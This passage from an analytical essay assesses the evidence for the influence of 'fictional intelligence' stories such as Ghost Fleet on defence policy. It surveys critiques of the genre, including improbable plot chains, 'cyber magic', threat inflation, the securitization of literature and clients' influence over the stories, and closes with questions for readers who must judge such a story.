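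Some of these claims are easy to accept because they can be checked. Congress publishes its hearings, and Singer's list includes a piece for the House Armed Services Committee from February 2023. The military reading lists are also public, though they don't show whether anyone read the book. Army Times reports that the novel led to Marine Corps workshops where troops discussed what tools and information they would need in a future war. The newspaper discloses that its reporter, Hope Hodge Seck, has worked as a consultant for Useful Fiction, so the article is weaker confirmation than an independent report would be.

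The investigations are harder to assess, because confirming them would require knowing which body investigated what and whether its staff cited the novel as a reason. The firm's own summary of the book's impact does not mention the investigations, though it makes large claims elsewhere.

The claim about the ship programme is the most impressive and deserves the most caution. Useful Fiction says only that the novel's insights were "woven into" the programme, which is vaguer than the claim New Lines reports. The shared name is weak evidence of influence, because the novel borrowed it from the real reserve fleet. The novel's old ships also have human crews, while the real programme is an attempt to send ships to sea with nobody aboard.

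A statement from the officials who chose the programme's name would establish where the name came from, but not how much *Ghost Fleet* influenced the programme. People can name a project after a novel they enjoyed without having taken the project from it. Evidence of influence would be a planning document that changed after its writers read the book, or an official's account of what the Navy would otherwise have done.

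### Research on stories and persuasion

The commissions themselves have produced little evidence of the stories' effect, so the case for FICINT depends heavily on more general research. The idea of synthetic experience comes from the political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave, in *Synthetic Experiences* (2017). They argue that people judge real events by impressions from fiction, much as they do by their own memories. This should matter most where readers have no experience of their own, and few serving officers have fought a war between great powers.

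Daniel and Musgrave support the argument with psychological research on how people learn from fiction and with historical examples, above all Tom Clancy's novels. After his 1986 summit with Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik, Ronald Reagan recommended *Red Storm Rising* to Margaret Thatcher as a guide to Soviet intentions. This shows that a president took a thriller seriously as a source, but not that it changed his mind. Reagan distrusted Soviet intentions long before he read the book and may have liked it because it matched his views.

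Experiments deal with that problem by deciding at random who gets the story. In 2016, Kurt Braddock and James Price Dillard published a meta-analysis of many such studies, comparing people who had received a narrative with people who had not. Across 37 samples and 7,376 people, the correlation between receiving a narrative and holding the beliefs it favoured was 0.17. This means that the story accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in people's beliefs, a real but small effect. The correlation was 0.19 for attitudes and 0.23 for behaviour, though the behaviour figure comes from only five samples.

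Comparing a story with no message does little to help a client choose between a story and a report. Thomas Graeber, Christopher Roth and Florian Zimmermann came closer to that choice in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024). Participants estimated how favourable the reviews of imaginary products were after receiving either a statistic summarising many reviews or an account of one reviewer's experience. A day later, the effect of the statistic on their estimates had faded by 73 per cent and the effect of the story by 32 per cent.

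This supports Singer and Cole's belief that stories stay with people. It is also a little uncomfortable for them, because a single review stayed with people longer than a summary of many, which is better evidence. The experiment's stories were also brief anecdotes about consumer products, and officials may take months to act on a defence report.

None of these three works compares the effect of a FICINT story with that of the report it came from. The Australian commission would suit such a test because the white paper and the story cover the same reforms. A staff college could randomly assign officers to read the white paper, "An Eye for a Storm", or both. A month later, it could ask them what the reforms were, what might go wrong with them, and which they would fund first.

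## How such stories can mislead and what the authors answer

If readers remember stories longer than statistics, they will also remember any mistakes in those stories longer. Most of the published criticism concerns *Ghost Fleet*, but a commissioned story of a few pages can have the same faults. Some of the sharpest critics work for the armed forces, and at least one of them likes the genre.

### Detail that hides a low probability

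Eric M. Murphy, a mathematician and strategist for the US Air Force, bought *Ghost Fleet* because of its glowing reviews and regretted it. In *#Reviewing Ghost Fleet* (The Strategy Bridge, 2015), he argued that the novel badly misrepresents risk. He could accept almost any one of China's early successes or the American blunders, but the plot depends on all of them, which he compared to forecasting heads on every toss in a series.

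A reader who finds every chapter of the book plausible can still overestimate how likely the whole war is. Suppose the opening attack needs five things to go right: the laser blinds the American satellites, the tampered chips cripple the F-35s, the hackers stay unnoticed in the Defense Intelligence Agency's network, a new Russian technique finds the American submarines, and the tanks reach Honolulu hidden in cargo ships. If each has a 70 per cent chance, an invented but generous figure, and none affects the others, the chance of all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. With ten such events, it drops below 3 per cent.

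First of the Month's *Very Serious Fantasts*, another review of the novel, makes the same complaint using examples from history. The reviewer grants that secret weapons and sudden betrayals occur, but objects that in the novel "they all happen on the same day, they all work perfectly", and they all hit the same side. In the Second World War the Germans had a jet fighter, the British had broken German codes and the Soviets had the T-34 tank, but none of these advantages worked perfectly.

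But the parts of a war plan affect one another, and 17 per cent is too low if one success makes the next more likely. Without satellites, for example, the Americans are less likely to notice a suspicious cargo ship. If each success raises the chance of the next to 90 per cent, the chance that the whole plan works rises to 46 per cent. It can't exceed 70 per cent, because the whole plan can't be likelier to succeed than its least likely step. One step may also make the others less likely to succeed, since every extra secret operation gives American intelligence another chance to discover the plan, and one discovery could put the whole Pacific Fleet on alert.

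Murphy thought the endnotes made matters worse because they raise a reader's confidence in the plot without making it more likely. An anecdote Cole and Singer tell with some pride partly supports him. An admiral yawned during a meeting of the Joint Chiefs and explained that *Ghost Fleet* had kept him up at night. One of its frightening scenarios involved his own programme, and an endnote showed him that the authors had not made it up. They say the conversation eventually led to an investigation to fix the weakness.

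The usual defence is that a story is not a prediction. Murphy expected this, and answered that Singer and Cole's interviews suggested they thought such a war possible and perhaps even probable. Their 2020 article also allows that FICINT can sometimes be "an act of prediction". The defence works for a modest use of the novel like the admiral's, because he needed only the weakness in his programme to be real, and repairing it could help in many other conflicts. It fails when someone cites the novel as a reason to prepare for this particular war. They would then have to answer Murphy's question of how much a country should pay to remove a danger whose probability is close to zero.

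### Missing strategy and "cyber magic"

Mark Jacobsen, a US Air Force colonel who also writes science fiction, is more interested in what the novel leaves out. In *The Uses and Limits of Speculative Fiction* (2023), he reviewed it with two later novels about a war between China and the United States: *2034*, by Elliot Ackerman and the retired admiral James Stavridis, and *White Sun War*, by the retired Australian general Mick Ryan. He credits *Ghost Fleet* with making many readers take such a war seriously, but calls it "starkly astrategic". By replacing the Communist Party with the Directorate, Singer and Cole avoid working out what the party wants and what limits it. Trade between the two countries hardly matters once the fighting starts. The risk of nuclear escalation, which Jacobsen thinks would overshadow any real war, is nearly absent.

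Murphy noticed the nuclear gap too, and pointed out that *Red Storm Rising*, the Clancy novel that inspired Singer and Cole, had dealt with the problem directly. *Ghost Fleet* partly explains the gap. According to the First of the Month review, America's only nuclear weapons in the novel seem to be on submarines, which the enemy can find and would destroy as soon as the submarines received an order to fire. This doesn't account for the land-based missiles and bombers that the real United States also has.

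Jacobsen borrows the phrase "cyber magic", meaning a hack that achieves whatever the plot requires, from Benjamin Woodson's review of *2034* and applies it to all three books. For *White Sun War* he adds "autonomy magic", meaning robots and drones that perform far better than real ones will in the near future. AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, so some feats that looked like magic to Jacobsen may now seem plausible. But even a very capable machine needs repairs and faces opponents who adapt to it. So ABLE's faultless battle in the Dstl anthology is a kind of autonomy magic, however intelligent one expects such systems to become.

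Cole and Singer also dislike magic, and complain that in most films and wargames a hacker simply goes "clickety clack" on a keyboard. Their technology rule limits how a hacker gets in, but not how much damage follows or how many hacks succeed on the same morning.

When accused of loving gadgets, Singer and Cole point to the Americans' early defeat. This answer fits the beginning of the novel better than the end. Jacobsen notes that a railgun reverses the course of a key battle and that the story closes with one of its rounds hitting a decisive target. A reader could reasonably conclude that the Navy's mistake was to buy the wrong machines.

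The endings of all three books trouble Jacobsen. In *2034* a powerful third country has to step in, and at the climax of *White Sun War* the United States produces extraordinary technology that it had held back. He thinks the authors struggled because a war between these two countries would have no clear end, not because they lacked imagination. The lack of a clear end may be the most useful thing a strategist can learn from the books.

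Jacobsen also rejects the excuse that a novel is only fiction, arguing that authors who want to influence policy should answer for the quality of their ideas. His criticism comes from inside the field. He was deputy director of Blue Horizons, the Air Force group that has used Singer and Cole's firm for a workshop, so he had little reason to want the genre to fail. Liptak, who had earlier published one of Jacobsen's stories in an anthology, welcomed the review in *Looking for future wars* and described such books as tools rather than roadmaps.

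### Threat inflation

The Diplomat's 2015 review *Can Fiction Predict the Future of Warfare?* recommends *Ghost Fleet* but finds it perhaps "slightly guilty of threat inflation", meaning that it presents a danger as larger or likelier than the evidence supports. The reviewer compares it with the invasion novels that Britons and Germans wrote before 1914. In William Le Queux's *The Invasion of 1910*, a German army of 40,000 occupies London. Le Queux also told readers that more than 5,000 German agents were working in Britain. In a German novel from 1900 by Karl Eisenhart, Germany defeats the British with a new electric battleship.

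These writers tended to exaggerate the enemy's strength and the reach of its spies. They also imagined the war their own planners expected, which is called mirror-imaging. Americans were preoccupied in 2015 with cyberwar and with weapons that keep ships away from a coast, and the reviewer saw mirror-imaging in this focus on the type of war the United States would be good at in the long run. The Directorate, a group of generals and tycoons, is a good example of an exaggerated enemy. Three years after seizing power, it governs China efficiently and without corruption, though the First of the Month reviewer observes that China's generals and tycoons are thoroughly corrupt today.

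The Chinese officer saw the novel as a case for an American build-up. Singer and Cole replied that the war neither starts nor ends well for the United States. This is reasonable as a denial that they want a war, but it doesn't answer the claim about the build-up, because a disastrous war is a very good argument for spending on prevention. In *The Invasion of 1910*, too, Britain wins only after terrible losses, and the point was that the Royal Navy needed more money.

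Singer and Cole have also advertised this use of the method. In their 2020 article, they listed "justifying the next budget" among the tasks FICINT can help with. In 2025 they said clients had used it to make the case for "billion-dollar investments that wouldn't have been approved otherwise".

A frightening story may still describe a real threat, as Arthur Conan Doyle's "Danger!" did in 1914. In it, submarines attack the ships carrying Britain's food. The authorities ignored his warning. Singer and Cole were also early to take rivalry with China seriously, so the charge that they exaggerate the threat applies better to the Directorate's competence and its invasion of Hawaii than to their general concern about China.

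*‘Fictional intelligence’ can blind us to real-world dangers*, a Today in the Markets column on the Dstl anthology, adds that remote futures can distract from present threats, such as a nuclear confrontation over Crimea. Singer largely accepted this, telling the columnist that the attacks on Pearl Harbor and of 11 September 2001 had been predictable, but people had failed to pay attention.

Singer was less willing to accept another point in the column, the novelist Ursula Le Guin's view that science fiction describes its own time more than it predicts the future. He said that he and Cole had immersed themselves in British military history and talked to serving officers. Such research makes a story more accurate about the army as it is, but it does little to prevent mirror-imaging, because serving officers hold the expectations that the story should test.

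### Fear and the securitization of literature

Anders Engberg-Pedersen, a Danish professor of comparative literature, objects to the whole project. His article *The National Security Novel* (2025), in the journal Critical Inquiry, traces what he calls the securitization of literature. In the study of international relations, securitization begins when someone with authority presents an issue, such as migration, as a threat to survival. If the audience agrees, officials can bypass the ordinary political debate over drawbacks and alternatives and take urgent measures that would otherwise meet resistance.

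Engberg-Pedersen sees fiction itself being securitized as novels merge with policy and military strategy. The stories can then help to securitize other subjects. His book *Martial Aesthetics* (2023) contrasts them with simulations in which soldiers rehearse a war until they can fight it as well as possible. FICINT writers more often imagine the worst, to frighten readers into acting before the catastrophe happens.

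Cole and Singer also count on emotion to move readers to act, and they compare FICINT to smoothies in which parents hide spinach from their children. The disagreement is over whether this is good for the reader. Fear makes people readier to act, but it doesn't help them judge the proposed action, and fear of a false threat would move them just as much. Right after finishing the Solarium Commission's story, readers were easier to win over to its recommendations but poorly placed to compare them with alternatives.

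*Martial Aesthetics* also argues that the genre fails to imagine any solution except war and more advanced military technology. Engberg-Pedersen offers Phil Klay's novel *Missionaries* as an example of what war fiction can do instead. In it, a Colombian mercenary who helps direct missile strikes in Yemen realises that he has never spoken to a Yemeni. Engberg-Pedersen returned to the subject in November 2026 in a *Weekendavisen* article, whose introduction calls the similarity of the imagined futures striking.

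The claim about solutions is too sweeping. The Solarium story leads into proposals for legislation, and the Australian one promotes better education for officers. The complaint about similarity is harder to dismiss, since writers who follow the same rules for similar clients will tend to imagine similar futures. Cole and Singer's advice to use a varied cast could help if the cast includes people outside the armed forces, such as a diplomat or someone living under the drones' flight path, who would add more than another officer.

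Cole and Singer can also argue that a story's value may lie in the disaster it prevents. Engberg-Pedersen could accept that aim and still ask how the disaster should be prevented. A reader who wants to prevent the war in *Ghost Fleet* might buy missiles or try to settle a dispute over a gas field, and the novel is far more helpful for the first than the second.

### The car and the traffic jam

Another complaint is that military planners take the gadgets from science fiction and ignore its social criticism. Will Slocombe, who studies how science fiction shapes ideas of the future and has worked with members of the armed forces, argued this in 2021 in The Conversation's *Militaries plunder science fiction for technology ideas but turn a blind eye*. He quoted the writer Frederik Pohl, who thought a good story should predict "not the automobile but the traffic jam".

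Slocombe's main example was a report by British and German defence planners on human augmentation, the use of technology to improve people's bodies and senses. The report treated the human as a platform to optimise. Science fiction writers have usually linked augmentation to new inequalities and conflicts. Slocombe wanted planners to consider, for example, who would sell cheap enhancements on the black market and what would happen when employees brought their own to work.

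Liptak, in *The role of the military's science fiction*, answered that "the opposite is true". He was annoyed to find his own articles among Slocombe's sources, and he named *Ghost Fleet* and *Burn-In* as attempts to draw attention to worrying futures. *Burn-In* supports his view, because its robots matter mainly for the unemployment and political anger that follow them. Cole and Singer have also written that AI could widen inequality through lost jobs and biased algorithms.

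Some military teachers also assign fiction for its social questions. *Imagine and Adapt* (2026), a reading list from the Institute for Future Conflict at the US Air Force Academy, includes N.K. Jemisin's novelette *Emergency Skin*, which raises the problem of relying too much on AI and is a favourite with the cadets.

So Slocombe has a case against the augmentation report, but not against FICINT as a whole. Individual stories can still have the same fault. "The AI of Beresford Bridge", for example, presents the technology and warns that it can be biased, but doesn't show what that bias would lead to.

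### When the client pays for a story about its own plans

Murphy suspected *Ghost Fleet* of promoting a "think-tank agenda", although Singer and Cole wrote it for a commercial publisher. Commissioned stories raise the more direct question of whether a writer will show a paying client's plan failing. Singer and Cole's firm tells customers that their goals help to determine the narrative, and that the purpose is to drive change. The hero of *Task Force Talon*, the Army's novel about its field manual, can make mistakes, but letting him lose while following the manual faithfully would take some courage from both writer and client.

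Clients sometimes accept bad news in these stories. ABLE defeats a reformed British army, and the robot dogs in Cole's NATO story malfunction. But the reform is invented, and the robots are only equipment. A command that has just published its strategy may find it much harder to approve a story in which that strategy is the problem.

The supposedly open-ended wargame in the Dstl story illustrates the problem of foregone conclusions. A client that wants to avoid one could ask someone outside the responsible office, perhaps a member of a red team, to choose what goes wrong. It could also publish its instructions to the writers, so that readers know which conclusions it asked for.

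### Questions to ask of a story

Anyone who has to approve a FICINT story, or act on one, can put these objections to practical use:

- Which events does the plot need, and how likely are they all together? Do the notes support that combination, or only the separate parts?
- Why does nobody escalate, negotiate or give up? If nuclear powers are fighting, what keeps the war conventional?
- When does each important machine fail, and how does the enemy adapt to it?
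- What evidence is there that the real adversary has these aims and this degree of competence?
- After the fear has worn off, does the proposed response still look better than the alternatives, including the non-military ones?
- Who outside the armed forces gains or loses from the technology?
- Who paid for the story, and could the client's own plan have failed in it?
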